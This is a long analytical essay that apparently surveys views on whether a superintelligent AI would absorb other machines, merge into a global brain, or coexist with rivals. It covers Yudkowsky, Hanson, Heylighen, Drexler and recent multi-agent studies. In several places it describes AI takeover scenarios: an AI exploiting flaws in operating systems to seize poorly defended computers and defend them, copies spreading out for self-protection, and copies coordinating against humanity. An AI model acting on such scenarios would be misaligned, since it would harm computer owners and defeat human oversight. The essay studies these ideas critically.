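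Another of Yudkowsky's arguments implies that a rival AI would be harder to absorb than its hardware. Suppose two AIs with identical code each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so that their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". AIs with different designs would have even more trouble sharing thoughts. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that programmers writing a new AI program could sometimes obtain data for it, but did not buy another program's digested knowledge and plug it in. He allowed that this might change, and that the need for translation would be less likely to stop superintelligences. The practice has changed somewhat, since developers now often build on one another's published models or train one model on another's output. Still, a system that captured a rival's data centre might find it easiest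 to erase the rival and use the machines.

### How the first system could stay ahead

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky faced the economist Robin Hanson. According to a summary in Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, much as farming and industry had. Yudkowsky expected a "foom", slang for an extremely rapid rise in one AI's abilities, and thought a sudden gain in hardware was one way it could begin.

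Yudkowsky's example is an AI that runs on a cluster of a thousand processors and is slowly improving itself. It calculates that the changes it has already planned will take fifty years. So it looks for flaws in the code of operating systems and of the programs that direct Internet traffic, and takes over every poorly defended computer it can reach. Yudkowsky thought this might require only the patience to reason at a fairly low level about millions of bytes, rather than genius.

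The extra hardware doesn't change the AI's design and may be of limited use to it. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might let the AI improve itself only ten times as fast, which would still cut the fifty years to five. Any improvement it then made to its code would also apply across all of that hardware, so it would be likely to lead to more improvements than it would have before.

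He compared this with a pile of uranium. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. Adding uranium doesn't change this process, but it gives each neutron more material to pass through and so a better chance of hitting another atom. Past a certain size, each split causes more than one other on average, and the reaction keeps growing. Adding computers could likewise raise *r*, the ratio of each gain in the design loop to the one before, from below 1 to above 1.

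This is the closest any of these writers came to connecting the hardware loop to Good's design loop, and Yudkowsky treated the hardware as the trigger. He called "eating the Internet" an unclever act that is not "particularly recursive" in itself. In the same passage he wrote that renting a bigger cloud would work just as well, as would finding a product in such demand that the income from half the rented computers would cover the rent on all of them. His argument therefore does not require the system to absorb other machines or steal computing power.

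This requires *r* to jump past 1 rather than rise to it gradually, and Yudkowsky also argued that it would. An investor who spends the interest on a bond receives the same amount every year, so total earnings grow in proportion to time, *y* = *mt*. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, earnings grow at a rate proportional to their current size, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so they grow exponentially. Human researchers, whose brains stay the same, already produce roughly exponential progress in computing. Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd if progress remained merely exponential once the improving computers were doing the research. He expected it to either die away or explode, since a smooth, manageable rise would require it to pass through a narrow "keyhole" between the two.

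Growth can look steady for decades under a range of feedback strengths. Suppose growth follows d*y*/d*t* = *my*^*p*, where *p* measures how strongly present ability feeds future gains. Only *p* = 1 gives exponential growth, and anything above 1 eventually reaches infinity. But if *y* starts at 1 and *m* is 0.1 a year, *y* after fifty years is about 58 when *p* is 0.9, about 148 when *p* is 1, and 1,024 when *p* is 1.1. All three curves would look like fast, steady growth to people living through those decades, and the third doesn't reach infinity until year 100. For an explosion within weeks, the feedback would have to be a good deal stronger or the starting rate much higher.

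A head start also has to last. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay with the AI that made them, because other AIs could not easily use its code or its thoughts, and to compound. In a comment on one of Hanson's posts in the debate, he added that a good design can serve any number of users unless a patent prevents it, whereas an AI that had taken over the Internet's poorly defended computers "may then defend it against other AIs". This is the nearest he came to explaining why the winner would end up with all the computers, but he presented it only as a possibility and did not describe how the defence would work.

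Yudkowsky was confident about the direction of events but much less confident about their speed. He didn't believe anyone could calculate the course of a takeoff, because feedback would magnify every small bump. In his list of positions, he said the rise would probably be fast by human standards "if it happens at all", but that his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

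He also described a case that would partly weaken his argument. Programmers might push an AI to average human ability without its understanding its own workings. If it already used huge amounts of hardware, or made poor use of more, another hundredfold increase would not trigger rapid improvement. He thought this less likely than the alternatives but could not rule it out. AI does now use huge amounts of hardware, since developers run their most capable models in enormous data centres. An AI that starts there would gain proportionally far less from other people's badly protected computers than one that starts on a thousand processors.

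LessWrong's *Intelligence Explosion* briefly describes an AI whose first act of self-improvement is to gain access to other computers over the Internet. With their help, it works out how to build molecular machines. These turn a large section of bedrock into a supercomputer, which the AI uses to redesign itself. Existing computers matter only as a first step in this scenario, because the AI has little reason to keep using them once it can make better hardware out of rock.

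### Copies or one mind

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that a machine that acquires other computers would use them to think as a single mind. It might seek and acquire every computer in the world and still have good reason to keep them separate.

According to Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, a system can protect itself by making copies of itself or creating agents that promote its goals, and it will want to spread them out so that losing any one is less of a catastrophe. Each copy will still usually want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Every broken connection, however, would damage a single mind spread across the same computers. The drive for self-protection therefore favours copying in the same situation where the drive for resources is supposed to lead to absorption.

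More recent versions of the argument rely explicitly on copies of the AI. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) supposes that the first AI able to do almost any intellectual task a person can do will arrive around 2036. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, Karnofsky estimates that its developer could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to buy or rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so their number might quickly reach billions.

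In Karnofsky's version, the AIs still seek more hardware, and each gain makes the next one easier. But they are a vast population instead of a single mind, and none has to be smarter than a person or become part of another. Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that they would coordinate against humanity, and left the question of why they would for later essays.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares keep the claim that an AI with almost any goal could find a use for the world's resources, and they are certain that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. Sable, the AI in the book's fictional scenario, starts out on a huge number of chips owned by the company that built it and only later runs copies of itself elsewhere, so its rise no longer begins with absorbing the Internet. Sable does have one ability that the absorption view requires,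 which is that it thinks better the more machines it runs on in parallel, but this is a stipulation of the story.

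## The view that people and networks will merge into one mind

In the second view, people, computers and the links between them form a global brain. Heylighen (2012), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, described it as a network that solves problems and has new ideas without anyone in charge. Like the absorbing machine, the global brain would keep acquiring information, form a single mind and find each gain easier than the last. But it would not have to take anyone's computer, because people connect their machines to it for their own reasons and continue to use them for their own work.

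### Organism, encyclopaedia and shared consciousness

Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels and one of the idea's main defenders, traced it to three traditions. The oldest compares society to a living body. In the 1870s the British philosopher Herbert Spencer worked out this comparison in detail. He wrote that a society, like an animal, becomes more complex as it grows, that its parts come to depend on one another, and that it far outlives those parts. In *Metaman* (1993), the biologist Gregory Stock compared the spread of railways and communication networks to the growth of arteries and nerves.

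Another tradition aims at a universal store of knowledge. In 1935 the Belgian Paul Otlet, who founded the study of documentation, imagined machinery that would record everything in the universe as it happened. Anyone could then sit in an armchair and call up a passage on a personal screen. In 1938 H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date. He hoped it would give people a common understanding and so lead to peace. Heylighen thought Wikipedia came close to what Otlet and Wells wanted but was still far from an active brain, since an encyclopaedia does nothing until someone queries it.

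Writers in the third tradition expect a higher level of consciousness. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, held that evolution increases complexity and consciousness together. He expected the worldwide web of thought and communication, which he called the noosphere, to enclose the Earth in "a single thinking envelope". The Vatican suppressed these views, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955. The physicist Peter Russell coined the name "global brain" in the early 1980s and hoped that meditation would help people achieve a deeper unity. Heylighen found some wishful thinking in this tradition, since its writers tend to assume that a global brain will appear if people simply communicate more.

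### How separate people might become one system

The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress gave a numerical reason to expect a global brain. Complex systems tend to reorganise at a higher level once they have enough parts and the parts communicate fast and intensively enough. He put the number of parts needed at about ten billion, which was his figure for the neurons in a brain and is not far above the number of people on Earth. The Internet would let people communicate fast and intensively enough.

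Heylighen objected that the brain has closer to a hundred billion neurons, so humanity is far from the threshold. A better count would not fix the argument, because the number of parts matters less than what they do for one another. A human liver, for example, has well over ten billion cells in constant chemical contact but does not think.

The computer scientist Valentin Turchin used the term "metasystem transition" for the step in which separate units come under a new, higher level of control, as when single cells evolved into animals. He predicted that people would make the same step by connecting their nervous systems directly. Biologists consider such transitions rare because cooperative groups attract free riders, members who take the benefits and contribute nothing.

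Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a solution. In a group whose members communicate closely, the majority tends to impose its views on the minority. A free rider is usually a minority of one, and so comes under strong pressure to cooperate. Groups with the most cooperative rules then outcompete the others, and better communication lets such groups grow until they span the globe. But a group that included everybody would have no rivals, so competition could no longer favor cooperative rules. The evolutionist John Stewart suggested another mechanism, in which a warlord who seizes a community to exploit it learns to protect it and make it prosper. This mechanism also depends on rivals, because the warlord reforms only to avoid being replaced by one.

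Heylighen had a stronger argument for knowledge in particular. A person who shares a fact still has it, and someone who posts a program or a photograph may get corrections and a better reputation in return. Free riders therefore do little harm. Hardware is different because a processor working on one problem is not available for another. This explains much of the difference between the two views. A mind that grows by sharing knowledge can leave everyone better off, but one that grows by taking processors deprives their owners of them, as in *True Names*, where a billion people are left with blank screens.

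### A web that learns, and one that thinks

Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen also designed a way for the web to learn. They borrowed a rule from neuroscience, associated with the psychologist Donald Hebb, that neurons active in quick succession become more strongly connected. *The Global Brain FAQ* explains how this would work with web pages. It appears on Principia Cybernetica Web, the site of a project that Turchin, Heylighen and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn ran.

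Suppose many readers of a page about tides reach a page about the Moon's orbit a few clicks later. Each time this happens, the software adds weight to a direct link between the two pages. Once the weight passes a set minimum, the link appears on the page about tides, and later readers need only one click. Learned links that few people follow lose weight and eventually disappear.

A second program uses the links to do what Heylighen called thinking. It activates the pages about a few starting concepts, then spreads the activation to neighbouring pages in proportion to the strength of each link. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) reported that a prototype given the words "building", "work" and "paper" returned "office".

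This is a reasonable imitation of how one idea calls up another, although in the prototype a person chose the words and the associations came from people. Principia Cybernetica Web accepts that an intelligent web would only give advice, and that it would cease to exist if people stopped using it. Someone who lost the connection would lose only a good adviser, so using the web this way is querying it, which is far from being part of a larger mind. Heylighen expected the boundary to blur as people began wearing computers and eventually connected them to their nerves. A person might then only have to think about going home for a taxi to arrive.

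It is also less clear now that nobody would be in control. A learning web needs either a common standard for every server or one huge database of links and browsing habits. The FAQ dismissed the database as a short-term solution that fitted badly with the idea of a global brain. But online shops and video sites have built their recommendation systems roughly that way, and each company controls what its system has learned.

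The AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out a more ambitious plan in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, written in about 1996. He argued that no single computer of the time could support human-level intelligence, but all the computers on the Web together could. He thought building one enormous machine would be self-defeating. If engineers took three years to wire together 100,000 of the best chips, and chips doubled in speed every eighteen months, the finished machine would be only as powerful as 25,000 of the latest ones. But the Web improves whenever somebody buys a new computer.

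In this plan, each web page would contain a small program and act like a neuron or a cluster of neurons, and the links would act as synapses. Goertzel warned that connecting clever programs at random would no more produce a mind than connecting pieces of brain tissue at random. The programs would need the right organisation. For this he offered a mathematical model of the mind, though he admitted that nobody had specifically confirmed it. The resulting mind would at first be separate from people, who would interact with it through their screens. Later it would incorporate most or all of them.

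Goertzel's plan is therefore close to the first view. The mind would run on other people's computers and then absorb the people. He expected this within years, but it did not happen, and large data centres have since eased the shortage that motivated the plan.

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen also estimated when the change would happen. He fitted technical and social progress to a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity around 2040. Nothing real becomes infinite, so he interpreted the date as the point at which society would change into a global brain. The curve could equally mean that growth will slow down before then.

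### People as cells

In the second view, the cells of the growing body are people, rather than computers as in the first view. Heylighen thought it useful to treat human society as an organism, though he did not claim that it strictly is one. He thought society was more like a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can live alone as well as together, than like an ant colony. He also pointed out that cells specialise early and permanently, while people can change jobs.

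Heylighen counted only world society as a complete organism, because any single country imports people, goods and knowledge. A global brain of this kind already includes nearly everyone, so it has to grow mostly by connecting its members more closely. A machine that absorbs databases and networks, by contrast, starts as a complete mind and grows by adding parts.

Cells also have a reason to cooperate that people lack. Nearly all the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes, so a skin cell that dies for the body still helps its genes survive. In this respect, a thousand copies of one AI program would resemble a body more than humanity does, so the comparison with cells fits the first view better than the second.

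Spencer didn't think the comparison extended to the mind. In a higher animal, consciousness is concentrated in one small part, and the rest of the body feels nothing itself. In a society it is "diffused throughout the aggregate", because the members are separate and none can give up feeling so that another may feel for all. Heylighen replied that Spencer knew of no global information network and so could not have recognised a social brain. This only partly answers the objection, because each person still feels separately even if a network can carry information from everyone to everyone.

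The FAQ's example of a collective emotion supports Spencer. The FAQ treats a feeling as a goal-seeking system's reaction to something that helps or hinders it, and mentions the grief after Princess Diana's death. Millions of people grieved, and news coverage made them grieve at the same time. The example does not require a collective mind that grieved as well.

People have objected to comparing society to an organism on political grounds since antiquity. According to Heylighen, the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa calmed a revolt of the common people by telling them that the hands should not rebel against the rest of the body. Critics on the left have seen the comparison as an excuse for keeping the ruling class in place, and those on the right as an excuse for totalitarian government.

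Heylighen answered that integration increases freedom. In *The Global Superorganism*, he gives the example of the traffic code, under which drivers give up the right to choose a side of the road and in exchange can travel almost anywhere without crashing into one another. He thought the rules of a connected world would mainly constrain dictators and dominant organisations, since each would depend on too many others to control them.

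He also argued that a superorganism that suppressed its members would be stupid. According to a principle from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, a controller needs at least as much variety as what it controls, so a central authority can't manage every detail of a complex society. It does better to leave decisions to the parts, as a hospital does when it hires a cleaning company and checks only that the rooms are clean. Even ants find food more efficiently if some of them wander off the trail.

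The traffic code shows that some common rules increase freedom, but it treats all drivers alike, and the rules of a global system might not treat everyone alike. The argument from variety is weaker still, because the parts of a system can differ enormously without being free, as liver cells and nerve cells do. Heylighen's answer to free riders also conflicts with his answer to critics of the superorganism. He argued that conformity keeps people cooperating, but also that their refusal to conform makes the whole intelligent. He could reconcile the two if people conformed only in how they treated one another, but the mechanism he relied on applies to beliefs and ideas as well as to morals.

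### Humanity as the thing that expands

In another version of this view, people enlarge their own minds and then perhaps join them, rather than becoming cells. Vinge called the first step "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely an easier route to superhuman ability than AI, since the hardest problems of building a mind are already solved in people. He estimated that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

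Some of the projects he suggested were modest. Chess tournaments could admit human-computer teams, and software could run meetings so well that the participants formed a "combination organism", more effective than any of its members. Other projects required surgery, such as an implant that carried 100 bits a second, which would greatly help stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but it would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes.

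Chess players began to compete in teams with computers in 1998, and for some years a good team could beat a good program. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Chess is a narrow case, but it suggests that using computers to amplify human intelligence may be a stage on the way to AI rather than a lasting alternative.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building a superintelligent machine, but decided he couldn't promise this. He thought amplification might create "a rather sinister elite", and that a machine built from scratch could turn out kinder than amplified people, because people evolved to compete over millions of years.

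Vinge expected minds to merge, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had already described how they might. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) imagined a surgeon replacing a patient's brain with a computer simulation, about a hundred neurons at a time, while the patient stayed awake and checked that nothing felt different. The patient's mind would then be a program. Once people understood such programs well enough, they could combine two people's memories, with labels to show what had happened to whom.

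Moravec thought that because nobody could store all the world's knowledge, people would constantly borrow skills from others who were better at them. He thought this would gradually wear away individuality and produce "an incredibly potent community mind", though minds that share skills can still remain separate. He would have included dolphins, whales and perhaps giant squid in this community mind. It would spread from the solar system, "converting non-life into mind", and might fuse with any other minds it met.

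In his later essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) reached a different result, though he again expected intelligence to spread through space and turn everything it reached into computing machinery. He estimated that a person could fit into 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 10<sup>18</sup> with a simulated body and surroundings, so a city of a million people would need 10<sup>24</sup>. By his estimate, the solar system has about 10<sup>56</sup> atoms, which could store 10<sup>54</sup> bits at a hundred atoms per bit, enough for 10<sup>30</sup> such cities.

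Many minds live in this cyberspace, and they trade with one another for memory and computing time. Some go bankrupt and shrink or merge with others, as companies do. Human minds fare badly there because simulating a body takes a lot of computing. Moravec compared them to a person in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To compete, they would replace one part of themselves after another with more efficient programs from the AIs. If he was right, people who used amplification to move into space would eventually no longer be human in any sense.

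Ray Kurzweil was more cheerful about the same prospect. *The Singularity Is Near* divides history into six epochs, and in the last, after people have merged with their technology, intelligence spreads from the Earth and saturates the matter and energy of the universe. This leaves open how many minds there would be. Moravec first imagined such a universe filled by one mind, and later by many. In the global brain literature, Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain* also leaves undecided whether the transition would produce one human "super-being" or many enhanced individuals, which it calls "meta-beings".

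### Testing whether a network thinks

A network, like a library, can be useful without thinking, so evidence for a global brain has to show more than usefulness. Researchers have recently tried two kinds of test on groups of AI agents, which are programs that act on their own towards a goal. One kind measures whether the group is more capable than its members, and the other measures whether it behaves as an integrated whole.

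In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted a group as collectively intelligent if, without a set hierarchy or procedure, it outperformed its best member working alone. They tested for this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million accounts, by posting problems from agents that looked like ordinary users.

The study began with 2,158 very hard exam questions. Only 35 of the posts received any comments, and the discussion reached the right answer on three. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or unrelated to the problem. Working alone on the same 35 questions, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven right and GPT-5.2 got five.

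The agents did little better on easier tasks. For 103 school arithmetic problems, the researchers put the necessary facts in separate comments, so that an agent had to combine them. Other agents did not reply to 93 of the posts, though 11 of the 12 attempts to solve a problem succeeded. In the simplest test, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of the 50 threads, 35 got no response, and just six replies continued the count correctly.

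The agents were evidently able to combine information but seldom did. That counts against the hope that a large enough network will start to think by itself, but it is a weak test of what agents could do together if they had a reason to, since people on a social network also ignore most exam questions from strangers. Moltbook may also be unrepresentative. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found only about 185,000 active agents there and acknowledged doubts about how many posts came from humans. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raised the possibility that the activity was largely "a thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online.

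Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured integration instead. Ten agents running on the model GPT-4.1 each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many agents there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted in the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target, so they had to take on different roles.

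Riedl looked for information that the group had and its members did not. Two switches on a staircase give a simple example, if the light is on only when they are in different positions. Someone who knows the position of one switch can't tell whether the light is on, while someone who knows both can. One of Riedl's measures applies this idea to the group's error, *V*, and each agent's guess, *X*:

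*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − the sum, over all agents, of *I*(*X* now; *V* next)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *S* is positive, the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions can account for. The measure can miss a well-integrated group, because when several agents share the same information, it subtracts that information once for each agent.

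Across 600 runs, *S* was higher than chance would produce. The effect was weak in any one group, and the evidence for it came from pooling the runs. About 3.5 percent of individual runs passed the usual test of significance, below the 5 percent expected by chance. Giving each agent a personality made the agents differ more consistently. Also telling them to consider what the others might do made the groups much more stable, with lasting roles. Yet the groups found the target about equally often with or without these instructions.

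A group could therefore be integrated without being capable, and vice versa. Riedl did not claim that the groups outperformed a single agent, and warned against treating the result as evidence of consciousness, since much simpler systems show the same kind of structure. Neither study included people, who are essential parts of Heylighen's global brain. A direct test would compare what people can do with and without the network, and then check whether the whole knows or wants anything that no member does.

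Teams of agents with assigned roles and a common task are more promising than Moltbook, and Riedl noted that they often outperform a single agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats coordinated groups of AIs as a plausible route to superintelligence. It attributes the success of human organisations to parallel work and differences between specialists, and considers it an open question how far near-identical models can gain in the same way. If those differences are essential, a system that replaced every other mind with copies of itself would destroy some of what made those minds useful to it.

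## The view that no single system will take in the rest

In the third view, many separate systems continue side by side, however capable some become. Its defenders make two independent claims. One is that no project will get far enough ahead to overpower the rest. The other is that even a very capable system would gain more by dealing with others than by absorbing them. Most of these writers were arguing against a sudden intelligence explosion, not absorption, so some of their arguments apply to absorption only indirectly.

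### Many small improvements

Hanson has argued since 1998 that no project is likely to get far ahead of the others. That year he asked 34 people, including Good, Minsky, Moravec and Heylighen, to comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) records the exchange. The debate then continued for two weeks on the Extropians email list.

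Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to reach a point after which each gain in intelligence would bring another at least as large. In an email headed *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) asked what such an estimate could be based on, other than past cases of growing intelligence. People are the obvious case, since they know and can do vastly more than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago. Hanson drew three lessons from their history. People try the easy, valuable improvements first, which offsets the advantage of being smarter later. The whole economy improves together, rather than one creature improving itself. And large, easy improvements are very rare, so most growth comes from many small ones.

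If a system makes the easy improvements first, *r*, the ratio of each gain to the one before, falls as the system improves. Suppose the first gain is 10 units, and *r* starts at 1.2 and shrinks by a tenth each round. The next gains are 12, 13.0, 12.6 and 11.0 units, so the gains grow for only two rounds and then keep shrinking.

Yudkowsky objected that human history is the wrong comparison, because evolution shaped people, whereas a seed AI would shape itself. In *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson answered that AIs would face evolution too, since people or machines would copy some designs more than others. That is probably true, but it doesn't show how fast an AI could improve between rounds of selection.

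In *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) also offered evidence that seemed to contradict Vinge's expectation that faster thinking would bring faster progress. Economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and processors had then become much faster over the past century without much increase in growth.

Yudkowsky gave probably the best reply in his 2008 debate with Hanson. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, chip performance might double every seventeen months instead of every eighteen, because the engineers' brains would be no faster. But if the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed, the first doubling would take eighteen months, the next nine, and the next four and a half. Without a physical limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into three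 years. Yudkowsky called this case unrealistic and used it only to illustrate a strong feedback loop. The example does show that Hanson's evidence came from a period when faster processors hardly sped up the people designing them. That evidence is a weaker guide now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools good for improving one another. The company keeps its main improvements to itself, uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

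The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's process was not recursive enough, because better tools didn't give the team better brains.

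Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them. Leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products keep competitors close together. A resource worth much more than the effort needed to seize and defend it widens the gap, because whoever seizes it first gains a further advantage. Other people's computers would be such a resource if the absorption view is right. Hanson noted that one form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in farming and industry.

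### Trade and self-sufficiency

Copying could keep rivals close without giving any of them a reason to leave the others alone. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) supplies a reason. It discusses futurists' habit of imagining machines and communities that need little from anyone else, which Hanson suspected came from human minds having evolved in small, largely self-sufficient tribes. A small group could take over the world only if its progress in some technology depended solely on its own earlier progress, and if that technology were enough to give it power over everything else. Hanson thought the world had not yet seen such a technology. Chips, for example, keep getting harder to improve, and designers succeed partly because a richer world can spend more on the problem.

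A machine has a reason to buy services from other systems instead of absorbing them. If it absorbs the computers of a company that designs chips, it gains some processors but loses a supplier and has to design the chips itself. In *True Names*, the seizure of the world's processors causes a depression, which would also hurt the industries that make and repair processors.

The argument holds only while the machine needs its suppliers. In the 1998 discussion, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford suggested that superhuman minds would still depend on everyone else, and Vinge replied that they might soon have their own infrastructure. A machine with its own mines, factories and power stations would lose little by putting its former suppliers out of business, but it would also have less use for their old computers.

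Vinge still accepted that a dominant AI might never appear. He liked the physicist Michael Nielsen's comparison with bacteria, which live around and inside people but have never come under human control. Vinge also suggested that superintelligences might want to live in different places, such as the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He was less reassured about the second- and third-rate superhumans who might have to stay on Earth.

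*Dreams of Autarky* ends with Hanson's prediction that software would be collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single module that could pass a Turing test by convincing someone in a typed conversation that it is human. This now looks wrong, because language models could hold such conversations while software as a whole was still worse than people at most kinds of work. Hanson later put human-level AI at least a century away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. That now looks far too long, since AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even if Hanson is wrong about when AI will arrive, he could still be right that nobody will have a monopoly on it.

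### Services in place of one mind

The engineer K. Eric Drexler expected AI to improve very fast but saw no need for a single dominant mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) reasoned that advances in AI let people gradually automate human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. The result is Good's design loop spread across an industry of tools and laboratories, and no program has to rewrite itself.

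Drexler called the outcome "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a limited task, and one of those tasks is developing new services. In his example, a superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, chemistry and history, but its task is only to turn one text into another. If its developers optimise it for efficiency as well as quality, it will use computing power only on the text it is translating. Every extra computer counts against the translator's efficiency, while Bostrom's paperclip machine kept acquiring computers because it had no such penalty.

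Drexler's model assumes that people can combine narrow services to get very broad abilities without losing much compared with a single general agent. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson collected objections from several critics who doubted this. Rohin Shah expected a single agent to do better at most tasks once someone could build one, because deep learning had repeatedly favoured systems that learn a whole task at once over systems that engineers divide into parts. Another critic thought that if many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to unify them. Peter McCluskey considered a project to cure cancer in which human checks on each subtask might delay the cure by hours or months. He could not think of a realistic case where he expected such a delay to create a strong incentive to use a single agent, but he found this one "close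 enough to be unsettling".

Hanson saw a parallel with Marx and Engels, who expected a monopolist to dominate each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few giants. Economists have since studied when firms make things themselves and when they buy from others. Doing the work in-house tends to be better if it needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or if a useful contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thought that AI would follow the same pattern, and that even the machine learning systems of 2019 had more internal structure than their admirers noticed.

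Shah was closer to the truth about the design of AI systems than Drexler, who had argued that general agents offered no compelling value. The same general model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions, and companies compete to sell agents that can work for hours on loosely defined projects. Drexler's distinction between developing AI and using it has proved more accurate. Developers generally train a model in one process and then run many fixed copies of it, and a copy translating a letter does not redesign itself as it works.

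Even if Drexler was right about everything else, one company might own all the services he described. He accepted that automated research is compatible with strong centralisation, and that services could help someone build a dangerous agent. He hoped that before that happened, other people would have highly capable services and would have used them to prepare defences. So the services model gives a good reason to doubt that superintelligence must be one mind, but not much reason to think that power over it will be widely shared.

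### Slow experiments and slow institutions

Some critics of the intelligence explosion argue that a machine's surroundings would hold it back. The AI researcher François Chollet argued this in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In the summary that Crivello reproduced in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet described the brain as one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture. He thought that the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence, and that most of this intelligence lies outside people's heads, in their civilisation. Mind Matters (2018) quoted his further argument that none of the billions of human brains has, on its own, designed a greater intelligence.

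That record proves little, since nobody has built an airliner alone either, and a similar argument in 1900 would have ruled out aeroplanes. A seed AI would also start with the published work of millions of people. Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees suggests a reply to the rest of Chollet's case. A chimpanzee raised in a house full of books doesn't learn physics, so the brain, as well as the surroundings, must matter a great deal.

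If most intelligence lies in civilisation, as Chollet argues, a machine seeking more of it could even have good reason to absorb as much of civilisation as possible. Language models have already absorbed a large share of its texts. A working hospital or research group would be much harder to absorb, because its abilities depend on people, equipment and unwritten habits.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that more thinking is enough to solve any problem. He stressed that experiments take time. A researcher who thinks a million times faster still has to wait for the patients in a drug trial to respond. Someone who expects a dominant system could answer that the system would choose better experiments, run many at once and replace some with simulations, and that it could begin with problems that need no experiments. AI has advanced especially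 quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer within minutes. Kelly's point still holds for much of medicine, and for building factories and power stations, which depends on slow physical processes such as concrete setting.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, questioned whether anyone had given good evidence for the hypothesis that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argued that its leading defenders relied on assumptions about growth that they had not adequately supported. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he accused the philosopher David Chalmers of conflating intelligence with the ability to design AI. A system might become 10% more intelligent but only slightly better at designing its successor. Thorstad also found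 that many of Bostrom's examples described how AI might improve rapidly without showing that it would, and that others restated the hypothesis.

More evidence exists now than when Thorstad wrote, because AI does much of the programming and some of the research at the companies that build it. This shows that the design loop exists but not that each gain leads to a larger one, so his demand for evidence has been only partly met. The absence of an explosion also does not guarantee that there will be many systems, because a company whose AI improved at an ordinary pace could still buy out its rivals over thirty years.

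The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions limit how quickly AI can spread. Their 2025 essay, AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. If AI follows this pattern, a laboratory with a better model will have to wait for hospitals, courts and banks to adopt it, which will give its competitors time to catch up.

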